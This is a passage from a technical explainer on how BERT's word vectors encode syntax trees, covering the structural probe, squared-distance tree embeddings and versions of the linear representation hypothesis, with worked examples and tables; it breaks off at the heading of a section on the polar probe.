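# From the geometry of BERT to the linear representation hypothesis

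## BERT's word vectors, linear probes and the hypothesis of linear features

A language model represents every word of a text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers study the geometry of language models to learn how the positions of these points relate to grammar and meaning.

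Much of the early work, between 2019 and 2021, concerned BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning reported in 2019 that, after a single linear transformation, the distances between BERT's word vectors match the distances between words in a sentence's syntax tree. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) showed that the vectors for an ambiguous word such as "die" form separate clusters for its different meanings.

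Interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, now relies on a broader idea called the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in the vector space. Some of the BERT results may be early evidence for it. To judge whether they are, one needs to know what BERT computes, what a probe measures, and which of several versions of the hypothesis is meant.

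### From a sentence to vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that first splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. It usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rarer one into several pieces. For each piece, the network looks up a stored vector and adds two more, one for the piece's position and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. The word "bark" starts from the same stored vector whether the sentence is about dogs or trees.

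A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weight for every ordered pair of pieces, which sets how much the vector of one piece contributes to the new vector of the other. The next layer takes these new vectors as its input. The vector for "bark" now depends on the words around it. Such a vector, computed for one occurrence of a word at a given layer, is called a contextual embedding.

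BERT's base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and its large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. In the base version, a sentence of six words, each a single token, therefore has 72 contextual embeddings, one per word at each layer, not counting the special markers BERT adds to every input. A claim about "BERT's vector for a word" is incomplete unless it names the layer. Coenen and colleagues, for example, drew their syntax trees from layer 16 of the large model and looked for a subspace of word senses mainly in the final layer of the base model.

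BERT's vectors get their content from two training tasks. Devlin and colleagues trained the network on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. In the first task, they chose 15% of the word pieces at random, and the network had to predict the original piece at each chosen position. They replaced 80% of the chosen pieces with a blank placeholder and 10% with a random piece, and left 10% unchanged. Not always using the placeholder reduces the mismatch between training and later use, when the placeholder never appears. In the second task, the network had to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

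In a two-way model, every position can draw on every other. Without masking, the word to predict would leak into its neighbours' vectors and from there back to its own position, making prediction trivial. GPT models avoid this leak by predicting the next word and letting each position draw only on positions to its left. Researchers call two-way models encoders, while left-to-right models, including Meta's Llama models, are called decoder-only.

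The difference affects how models can represent syntax. In the sentence "The cat that we fed slept", BERT's vector for "cat" can reflect the verb "slept", four words later. In a decoder-only model, later words cannot influence the vector for "cat", so the model can encode the link between the two words only at "slept" or later.

### A sentence as a tree

A dependency tree connects the words of a sentence by attaching each word to the word it depends on. One word, usually the main verb, depends on nothing and forms the root. For the example sentence the tree looks like this:

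```
slept
└── cat
    ├── The
    └── fed
        ├── that
        └── we
```

"Cat" is the subject of "slept", so it attaches to that verb. The clause "that we fed" describes the cat, so its verb, "fed", attaches to "cat", and "that" and "we" attach to "fed". Full annotations also label each link with its type, such as subject or object.

Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two words. "Cat" and "slept" are four positions apart in the sentence but have a tree distance of 1. "Fed" and "slept" are adjacent but have a tree distance of 2, because the path between them goes through "cat". A measurement of syntax must distinguish tree distance from linear distance on pairs like these.

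Coenen and colleagues took sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English annotated with phrase-structure trees, and used a software library to convert these trees into dependency trees. Grammarians disagree about some attachments, such as whether a preposition governs its noun or the noun governs the preposition, so whether a tree is correct depends on the annotation convention.

### Directions, subspaces, linear maps and probes

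Three dimensions are enough to show the few geometric ideas needed here. Suppose a model gave four verbs the invented vectors in this table. The text below explains the results in the other columns.

| Word | Vector | Score with weights (2, 0, 1) | Score with weights (1, 0, 0) | After the map *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| walked | (3, 2, 1) | 7 | 3 | (1, 2) |
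| sing | (0, 4, 1) | 1 | 0 | (−2, 4) |
| sang | (2, 4, 2) | 6 | 2 | (−2, 4) |

In a toy model with three-dimensional word vectors, adding (2, 0, 1) to the vector for "walk" gives the vector for "walked", and adding it to the vector for "sing" gives the vector for "sang". The line through the origin along (2, 0, 1) is a direction, which represents past tense in this model. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. For example, the sums of multiples of (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) form a plane through the origin, which is a two-dimensional subspace.

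A linear map multiplies every vector by the same grid of numbers. The map *B* in the table turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*x* − 2*z*, *y*). Like any linear map, it sends equal differences to equal differences. It also sends (2, 0, 1), the difference between each verb and its past tense, to zero, so the two forms land on the same point. The choice of map therefore determines which distinctions show up as distance. Under *B*, the squared distance between "walk" and "walked" falls from 5 to 0, while that between "walk" and "sing" grows from 6 to 13.

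A probe is a small model that a researcher trains on a network's frozen vectors to predict some property, such as tense or part of speech. The simplest linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With weights (2, 0, 1) and a threshold of 4, it classifies all four verbs correctly. So does a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and a threshold of 1.5, although its weights point in a different direction. Adding (1, 0, 0) twice to "walk" gives (3, 2, 0), which the second probe classifies as past tense. But this is not the vector of "walked", and we can't infer from the probe's accuracy what the network would do with it.

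A probe's weights and the difference between two word vectors are different kinds of object, even when they consist of the same three numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point by considering a change of coordinates. If the probe's weights and the step from "walk" to "walked" are both (2, 0, 1), stretching the third axis tenfold changes the step to (2, 0, 10), but the probe's weights must become (2, 0, 0.1) to give the same scores. A network whose next layer compensated for the stretch would compute the same outputs as before. Equating a probe with a direction therefore requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles in the space.

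### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Most later work cites the formulation by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature *f* has its own direction *W*<sub>*f*</sub>, and if features active at strengths *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on yield the sum *x*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>2</sub> + … Only the step from features to vector has to be linear; the network may compute the features from the text non-linearly. They also allow a representation to have more features than dimensions, which they call superposition. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, and features along these directions interfere little if few are active at once.

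A feature that the network uses but does not represent along a single direction would count against this version. But as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, and an unusual enough choice can make an apparent exception linear.

Their wording also leaves open how many features the hypothesis covers. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a strong reading, that all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak reading, that some are. A single well-established exception would refute the strong reading. Smith considers it speculative, since many examples of linear features are little evidence that there are no nonlinear ones, but he considers the weak reading well supported. Only a model with no linear features at all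 would refute the weak reading. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that this makes it nearly immune to evidence, because a defender can always reply that an exception was not among the "some". *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses "weak" differently, for the hypothesis that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular shapes, of which only some are straight rays.

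Other versions of the hypothesis drop the requirement that each feature be a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported features, such as days of the week, that need more than one dimension. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, later conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas. The first was that features are one-dimensional, and the second was that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thinks the second matters more, and under it a feature may fill a subspace of several dimensions. Evidence against this version would be a feature whose vector changes direction as it gets stronger, or one that fails to add to other features.

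*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) states the linear subspace hypothesis as the claim that all the information about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in one linear subspace. If researchers could still recover the concept from what remained after removing the subspace, the claim would fail for that subspace.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) sorts existing uses of the term "linear representation" by what researchers do with a representation.

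- In the subspace version, pairs of words that differ only in one concept differ along a common line: "queen" minus "king" runs parallel to "woman" minus "man". Pairs whose differences line up no better than those of random words would count against it. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Park and colleagues found the expected alignment for 26 of 27 concepts; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part.
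- In the measurement version, a linear probe can read off the probability that a concept has a given value, for example that the output will be in French. It fails for a concept that only a non-linear probe can recover.
- In the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes one concept in the output and leaves the others alone. It fails if the output does not move, or if unrelated concepts move with it. After the words "Long live the", Park and colleagues added more and more of a male-to-female vector, and "queen" replaced "king" as the likeliest next word.

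They prove that the three versions fit together, given the right way of measuring angles. The proof covers concepts with two values and the model's last layer, just before the model converts the vector into word probabilities. Lee and colleagues warn against applying the proof to earlier layers, which is where the classic BERT result on syntax comes from.

### From a recovered tree to a direction

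Lee and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis for a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts, rather than asking whether it is true in general. They separate two questions. The first is whether some linear function of the vectors predicts the feature with an error below a stated tolerance. Probes can answer this, since it concerns what the vectors contain. The second is whether the network uses that part of the representation. Answering it takes an intervention, which means changing that part of the internal vectors and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

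Even a good answer to the first question does not show that a concept has a direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a flat boundary may separate the classes of a concept although no consistent direction leads from one class to another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, likewise treat the linear embedding of features and their linear decoding as two claims. The two are easy to confuse when looking at clusters of word senses, since "die" and "bark" can each have two well-separated clusters even if the step between clusters for one word has nothing in common with the step for the other.

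Syntax trees are even further from the 2022 definition. Tree distance is a relation between two words, unlike tense, which is a property of one word that a vector can contain more or less of. A linear map that recovers tree distance may use dozens of directions at once, and none of them has to represent anything on its own. Hewitt and Manning also did not set out to test whether features are directions. According to Lee and colleagues, they kept their probe linear so that it would be too weak to learn parsing by itself. Recovering a tree with a linear map therefore doesn't show that a feature is a direction.

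## How the structural probe recovers a syntax tree

A dependency tree and a table of the distances between its words contain the same information. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 reconstructs the tree, and counting the edges on the path between two words gives their distance. Hewitt and Manning (2019) used this equivalence in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to look for trees in the distances between linearly transformed word vectors.

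A language model might well need this information. Hewitt's blog post on the work, the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef has run out, not the store. Connecting "was" to "chef" helps a model predict how the story continues. The two words are neighbours in the tree, although five words separate them in the sentence.

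### From word vectors to distances

Each layer of the frozen network has its own probe, which takes that layer's contextual embeddings of a sentence as input. Treebank annotations apply to whole words, so Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of each word's pieces to get one vector per word.

The only parameters of the probe are the entries of a matrix *B* with *k* rows and *m* columns, where *m* is the length of the word vectors. Multiplying a word vector *h* by *B* gives a vector *Bh* of *k* numbers. The predicted tree distance between words *i* and *j* is the squared length of the difference between their transformed vectors:

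‖*B*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)‖² = (*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *B*<sup>T</sup>*B* (*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Hewitt and Manning squared the length because this worked better in practice; Coenen and colleagues later supplied a theoretical reason.

The right-hand side depends on *B* only through the product *A* = *B*<sup>T</sup>*B*, a symmetric *m* × *m* matrix. This matrix defines an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so determines lengths and angles. The ordinary inner product of two vectors *g* and *h* is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The inner product defined by *A* is *g*<sup>T</sup>*Ah* = (*Bg*)<sup>T</sup>(*Bh*), the ordinary inner product of the transformed vectors. One can therefore think of the probe as moving the points, or as leaving them in place and measuring the distances between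 them differently. In the second view, fitting the probe is an instance of metric learning, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) points out.

Like tree distances, the probe's distances are symmetric and never negative. But the distance between two different vectors can be zero if *B* maps their difference to zero, as the toy map in the previous section did with "walk" and "walked". *A* may therefore define only a semi-definite inner product and a "pseudometric". Hewitt and Manning wanted to allow for this because a network has to store many things besides syntax in the same vector, and a useful syntactic distance should ignore them.

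### Fitting the matrix and drawing the tree

To find *B*, Hewitt and Manning took sentences with known trees and minimised the total error over all pairs of words:

min<sub>*B*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> (1/|*s*|²) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> | *d*<sub>*T*</sub>(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, *w*<sub>*j*</sub>) − ‖*B*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)‖² |

Here *d*<sub>*T*</sub>(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, *w*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the true tree distance between two words of sentence *s*, and |*s*| is the number of words in it. A sentence of 40 words has 16 times as many pairs as one of 10, so dividing by |*s*|² keeps long sentences from dominating the sum. The optimiser adjusted *B* in small steps, on batches of 20 sentences, for at most 40 passes through the data.

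A parser only has to find the word that each word attaches to. The structural probe has a harder task because it must also get the distance right between words at opposite ends of the sentence. Hewitt and Manning saw this as an advantage, since a network could differ from the treebank on disputed attachments, such as those of prepositions, and still have roughly the right distances overall.

For a new sentence, the probe predicts a distance for every pair of words. These distances rarely fit any tree exactly, so the next step is to compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda et al., 2020) notes that the algorithm returns the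 correct tree even if the predicted distances are inexact, as long as they rank all the pairs in the right order.

The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true tree edges that the reconstructed tree contains. It ignores which end of an edge is the head and the type of grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

### A four-word example

The sentence "Cats we fed slept" is a shorter version of the earlier example. In its syntax tree, "cats" attaches to "slept", "fed" to "cats", and "we" to "fed". Of these three edges, only the one between "we" and "fed" joins adjacent words.

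Suppose a network gives the four words the vectors below, and training produces the map from the previous section, which turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*x* − 2*z*, *y*).

| Word | Vector *h* | Transformed vector *Bh* |
|---|---|---|
| cats | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| we | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| fed | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| slept | (2, 0.4, 0) | (2, 0.4) |

Written as matrices, the map and its inner product are:

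```
B = | 1  0  -2 |        A = BᵀB = |  1  0  -2 |
    | 0  1   0 |                  |  0  1   0 |
                                  | -2  0   4 |
```

The difference between "cats" and "fed" is (4, 1, 2). Its squared length is 16 + 1 + 4 = 21, but *B* turns it into (0, 1), with a squared length of 1. The same calculation for all six pairs gives this table:

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance before *B* | Squared distance after *B* |
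|---|---|---|---|
| cats, we | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| cats, fed | 1 | 21.00 | 1.00 |
| cats, slept | 1 | 13.36 | 1.36 |
| we, fed | 1 | 13.00 | 1.00 |
| we, slept | 3 | 8.16 | 4.16 |
| fed, slept | 2 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Before the map, the minimum spanning tree links "fed" to "slept", "cats" to "we", and "we" to "slept". None of these edges is in the true tree, so the UUAS is 0. After the map, the algorithm first links "fed" to both "cats" and "we", each at a distance of 1. It then links "slept" to "fed", at 1.16, instead of to its true neighbour "cats", at 1.36. The result has two of the three true edges, so the UUAS is 66.7%. Linking each word to the next would score 33.3%.

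The errors in the last column add up to 0.36 + 1.16 + 0.84 = 2.36. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 4² = 16, so this sentence contributes 0.295 to the loss. Further training could lower that figure by moving "slept" towards "cats" and away from "fed". But the same *B* is used for every sentence in the training data, and the overall loss may be lower with this error left in place.

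UUAS doesn't measure how far apart the probe puts words that share no edge. To measure this, Hewitt and Manning computed a rank correlation for each word between the predicted and true distances from it to the other words. In the example, both sets of distances from "we" give the order "fed", "cats", "slept", so the correlation is 1. For distances from "slept", the probe swaps "cats" and "fed", which lowers the correlation over the three words to 0.5. Hewitt and Manning averaged these correlations over sentences of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, and called the result the distance Spearman.

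A probe can have a higher UUAS but a lower distance correlation than another probe. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the same kind of matrix with a parser's loss, which rewards correct trees instead of correct distances. On multilingual BERT, this raised the UUAS for English by 11.1 points but lowered the distance correlation in all nine languages they tested. So a linear map can reach a higher UUAS than the structural probe does.

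### Depth and the direction of edges

Distance is symmetric, so it can't show whether "cats" depends on "slept" or "slept" on "cats". Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a separate probe, with its own matrix, to predict a word's depth, which is the number of edges between the word and the root. The predicted depth is the squared length ‖*Bh*‖² of the word's transformed vector. In the example, the true depths are 0 for "slept", 1 for "cats", 2 for "fed" and 3 for "we". When two words share an edge, the shallower one is the head.

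The depth probe's loss has one term per word instead of one per pair of words. The probe is also scored differently, by the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root and by the rank correlation between predicted and true depths.

Hewitt and Manning evaluated the two probes separately. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) combined them to get directed trees. Their algorithm makes the shallowest word the root, allows edges only from shallower to deeper words, and then searches for the directed tree with the smallest total distance.

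### Scores on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, using its standard training, development and test splits. They ignored punctuation when computing UUAS and root accuracy. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) count about 800,000 edges in the training split and about 47,000 in the test split.

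Hewitt and Manning probed BERT and ELMo, an earlier model whose recurrent layers build contextual embeddings by processing a sentence word by word. They compared the two models with four baselines.

- The left-to-right chain links every word to the next one and uses no vectors at all.
- ELMo's input layer gives each word a vector computed from its spelling, with no information about its neighbours or its position.
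- The decaying average mixes the input vectors of all the words in the sentence, and halves a word's weight with each step of distance.
- The random contextualiser passes the input vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, which no one has trained.

| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
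| ELMo, input layer | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Random contextualiser | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The chain's score shows that nearly half the edges in these English trees join neighbouring words, so a UUAS of 50 is not evidence of syntax. The random contextualiser scores about 11 points higher than the chain, and Hewitt and Manning found on inspection that this gain came mostly from simple departures from left-to-right order. The random contextualiser has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but none of its training, so the 17-point gap between them is a fair measure of what training added. The baselines did not include an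 untrained counterpart for BERT, and later critics questioned how much these comparisons prove.

Depth is easier to guess than distance. Even without context, the probe finds the root in more than half the sentences, presumably because some kinds of words, especially verbs, are much more likely than others to be roots.

The probe works best on layers around the middle of the network or a little beyond. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, lists Hewitt and Manning's best layers as 6 to 9 in the base model and 14 to 19 in the large one. Kulmizev and colleagues found a similar pattern in multilingual BERT, where layers 7 and 8 did best, though a learned weighted average of all the layers generally did better still. The best layer also depends on the measure. In BERT-large, layer 15 has the higher UUAS and layer 16 the higher distance correlation.

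In the probes behind the table, *B* was a square matrix, so it could use every dimension of the vectors. Hewitt and Manning also trained versions with fewer rows. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 to 128 rows for ELMo and both sizes of BERT, even though BERT-base has shorter vectors than the other two. With 64 rows, the predicted distances depend on at most 64 dimensions of the space, which is one-sixteenth of the total for BERT-large. That leaves plenty of room for other information, but it is still far more than a single direction.

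Many researchers have since fixed the number of rows at 64. Chen and Chin (2026) used 64 rows for 13 decoder-only models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. Vigneaux and colleagues also used 64 when they repeated the BERT experiment. Their probe reached a UUAS of 81.5 on the development sentences with vectors from partway through the eighth of BERT-base's 12 layers. This is close to the 2019 figure of 79.8, which came from the test sentences.

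Vigneaux and colleagues also broke the score down by grammatical relation. UUAS counts every edge equally, so frequent relations dominate it. Four of the 42 relations make up about two fifths of the edges they counted: determiners, prepositions, objects of prepositions, and nouns that modify other nouns. Most of these edges are short. The probe did best on fixed expressions such as "up to" and on passive auxiliaries, and worst on adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", where the edge runs from one verb to another and can span many words. Averaged over relations, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of linear distance and then levelled off.

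The probe also recovered a relation less well when its head words varied more in meaning. This variety, together with the average and spread of the linear distances, accounted for 74% of the differences in recovery between relations. A UUAS of around 80 is therefore compatible with a representation of syntax that works well for short, formulaic links and much less well for links between clauses.

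### One matrix for every sentence

Hewitt and Manning claimed that a single matrix can arrange the words of any sentence into its tree, including sentences it was not fitted to. They call this a global property of the space. Finding a linear map for just one sentence would mean little, because with 1,024 numbers per word and perhaps 20 words, such a map almost always exists. If the global property holds, one inner product on the space of word vectors gives approximate tree distances wherever the words occur and whatever the sentence is about.

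Hewitt and Manning compare this to the parallel steps in word analogies such as "king" and "queen". Both are regularities in the geometry of a whole space that no one trained the model to produce. But an analogy involves a shared difference between vectors, while the probe involves a shared way of measuring distance. Hewitt and Manning also note that they developed their hypotheses on recurrent models like ELMo and then applied them to BERT unchanged, so they had not tailored the idea to the model on which it worked best.

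The blog post applies the probe to layer 16 of BERT-large, using four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept subject and verb close together in all four. It did so even when the verb had the wrong, plural form, which suggests that it was not just pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. The trees had errors, and some attached "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do. Hewitt presents these cases as an illustration and leaves a systematic test to later work.

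The probe is linear so that a high score reflects what BERT represents rather than what the probe has learned from annotated trees. Earlier researchers had extracted trees with far more complex probes, which might have learned to parse from any informative input. As evidence that their own probe could not do this, Hewitt and Manning point out that it did no better than the left-to-right chain when applied to ELMo's input layer, and hardly better when applied to the decaying average.

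In a more recent check, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the vectors of a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled word order. The best UUAS at any layer was 9.3%. A random tree over 21 words contains on average 2/21 of the true edges, or 9.5%, so the probe had recovered practically no syntax. Even with hundreds of thousands of annotated edges to train on, a linear map could not build trees from vectors that lacked the necessary information.

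Because the probe is linear, a low score also wouldn't prove that a model fails to represent syntax. The model could represent it in a form that no linear map turns into distances, which the structural probe would miss. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network to parse more accurately from the same vectors.

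## Why squared distance fits trees, and what it says about directions

Hewitt and Manning could not explain why squared distances worked better in their probe, though they suggested in an appendix that the gradients during training might be responsible. Squaring keeps distances in the same order, so taking the square root of a trained probe's predictions would give the same tree, but squaring does change how closely the predictions can match the true distances. Coenen and colleagues found a geometric reason for the improvement. Squared distances can reproduce every tree, while ordinary straight-line distances cannot reproduce most of them.

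### Why ordinary distances fail

Suppose a word *R* has three dependents, *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and *C*<sub>3</sub>. Each dependent has a tree distance of 1 from *R* and 2 from each of the other dependents. If four points in a space of any dimension had exactly these straight-line distances, the path from *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>2</sub> through *R* would have length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the straight line between them, so *R* would have to be the midpoint of that line.

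By the same argument, *R* lies halfway between *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>3</sub>. But only one point has *R* halfway between it and *C*<sub>1</sub>, so *C*<sub>2</sub> and *C*<sub>3</sub> must be the same point, although their tree distance is 2. Any tree that branches contains a word with three neighbours, which leads to this contradiction. Only a chain, in which no word has more than two neighbours, can keep its ordinary distances.

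### A right angle for every edge

For squared distances, Coenen and colleagues assign each edge of the tree its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. They put the root at the origin and every other word at the position of its head plus the vector of the edge between them. A tree of *n* words has *n* − 1 edges, so *n* − 1 dimensions are enough.

A path of *m* edges between two words consists of *m* steps of length 1, each at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the two words is *m*, so Coenen and colleagues call the result a Pythagorean embedding.

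In "dogs chase small cats", both "dogs" and "cats" attach to the verb, and "small" attaches to "cats". With one coordinate per edge, the words have these positions:

| Word | Path from the root | Position |
|---|---|---|
| chase | (root) | (0, 0, 0) |
| dogs | chase → dogs | (1, 0, 0) |
| cats | chase → cats | (0, 1, 0) |
| small | chase → cats → small | (0, 1, 1) |

The difference between "dogs" and "small" is (1, −1, −1). Its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is also the distance between the two words in the tree. Their ordinary distance is about 1.73.

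Exponents below 2 fail for some trees because a word's dependents cannot all be placed far enough apart if there are many of them. They all lie at distance 1 from the word, and among *k* such points at least two have a squared distance of at most 2 + 2/(*k* − 1). With an exponent of 1.5, any two dependents, which are at tree distance 2, need a squared distance of about 2.52. For five dependents the limit is 2.5, so a tree in which a word has five dependents cannot be embedded. Exponents above 2 work for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

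Biologists use the same construction for evolutionary trees. In *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, Layer and Rhodes (2016) proved a result about it that also matters for syntax. If one vector joins two points and a second vector joins another two, their inner product equals, up to sign, the length of the path that the two routes share in the tree. Two different edges share no path, so they are perpendicular in every exact squared-distance embedding. Any two such embeddings of the same tree differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection.

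The result also removes Hewitt and Manning's worry that squared distances can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Squared distances break this rule only where three points form an obtuse angle, and Layer and Rhodes show that an exact tree embedding has no obtuse angles.

They also show that *n* points always span *n* − 1 dimensions. A probe with 64 rows therefore has enough dimensions to represent a tree of up to 65 words exactly, but it must use the same map for every sentence.

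Coenen and colleagues plotted BERT's transformed vectors for "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" beside an exact embedding of the sentence's parse tree, and the two looked alike. The shape of an exact embedding is essentially unique, so the better a probe learns to reproduce tree distances, the closer its output must be to that shape. The likeness therefore adds little evidence beyond the probe's accuracy scores.

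### Random branches and their error

Randomly chosen vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a network would not have to arrange perpendicular vectors in advance. Coenen and colleagues therefore also describe a random-branch embedding, which places each word at its head's position plus a random vector. Placing a word this way requires knowing only the position of its head.

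How far off are the resulting distances? In a space of *d* dimensions, draw each coordinate of each edge vector from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, so that the squared length of an edge is 1 on average. The difference between two words at tree distance *m* is a sum of *m* such vectors, some with their signs reversed. Each of its coordinates is normal with variance *m*/*d*, and the square of that coordinate has mean *m*/*d* and variance 2(*m*/*d*)². Adding up all *d* coordinates gives

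mean = *m*,  variance = 2*m*²/*d*,  standard deviation = *m*√(2/*d*).

For *m* = 4 and *d* = 64, the standard deviation is about 0.7, so words four edges apart would often look three or five apart. For neighbours it is about 0.18, so they would usually remain recognisable. In the full 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large, the standard deviation at distance 4 falls to 0.18.

Coenen and colleagues give a different formula, √(*m*/2*k*), which does not follow from their assumptions. They do not define *k*. If it is the number of dimensions, the formula gives 0.18 in the 64-dimensional example, a quarter of the correct value. Since 0.18 is roughly the standard deviation of the ordinary distance, they may have forgotten to square the distance.

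Random errors of this kind would average out over many edges, leaving every grammatical relation with a mean squared length of 1. But Coenen and colleagues found that the averages in BERT range from about 1.2, for verb particles and adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for passive auxiliaries, fixed multiword expressions and loosely joined clauses. They suggest that BERT's version of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. Such variation is geometrically possible, since Layer and Rhodes's proof covers trees whose edges have different lengths.

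Imperfect fitting could also make the edge lengths uneven, but length does not simply measure how hard an edge is to find. Vigneaux and colleagues recovered passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions best from BERT-base, yet these have some of the longest edges in Coenen and colleagues' measurements. Adverbial clauses were the hardest to recover and have some of the shortest edges.

### Does a relation have a direction?

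In an exact tree embedding, a word's position is the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root to that word. For example, "small" is at the vector for "chase → cats" plus the vector for "cats → small". This resembles the sum of feature vectors that Elhage and colleagues use to define a linear representation, with every strength equal to 0 or 1. Random branches also rely on vectors being nearly perpendicular, as superposition does.

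However, a feature such as past tense should have the same direction in every sentence, whereas the proof uses new edge vectors for each tree. The structural probe's score doesn't show whether BERT reuses edge vectors across sentences, because it depends only on distances within a sentence. Rotating each sentence's points by a different amount would make the edges point in unrelated directions from one sentence to the next without changing the score.

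Reusing one direction for each type of relation, such as subject or adjective, fails when two words attach to the same word by the same relation. In "dogs chase small grey cats", both adjectives attach to "cats". If the adjective relation always added the same vector, "small" and "grey" would both be at (0, 1, 1), so the distance between them would be 0, although their tree distance is 2.

Chains produce the opposite error, a squared distance that is too large. In "the lid of a jar of honey", "jar" modifies "lid" and "honey" modifies "jar". If each relation is a unit step in the same direction, the squared distance between "lid" and "honey" is 4, but their distance in the tree is 2. So if squared distances match tree distances exactly, a relation that occurs twice in a sentence can't have a fixed direction.

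If distances only need to match the tree approximately, relations can have partly consistent directions without changing the reconstructed tree. Suppose each edge vector has a part that it shares with all edges of its relation and a part of its own. Let *c* be the cosine between two edges of the same relation, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The squared distance is 2(1 − *c*) between the two adjectives and 2(1 + *c*) between the ends of the chain. As long as *c* stays below 0.5, both adjectives are closer to their noun than to each other, and the minimum spanning tree is still correct. Above 0.5, it links one adjective to the other.

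Coenen and colleagues did report directions for particular relations, but in BERT's attention weights. For each ordered pair of words, they listed the weights from all attention mechanisms in all layers of BERT-base and trained linear classifiers on these lists. One classifier detected whether two words were linked, with 85.8% accuracy on a balanced set of pairs. Another picked the right relation out of 30 for 71.9% of linked pairs. But we cannot determine from a direction in attention weights how the contextual embeddings of two linked words differ.

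### The polar probe

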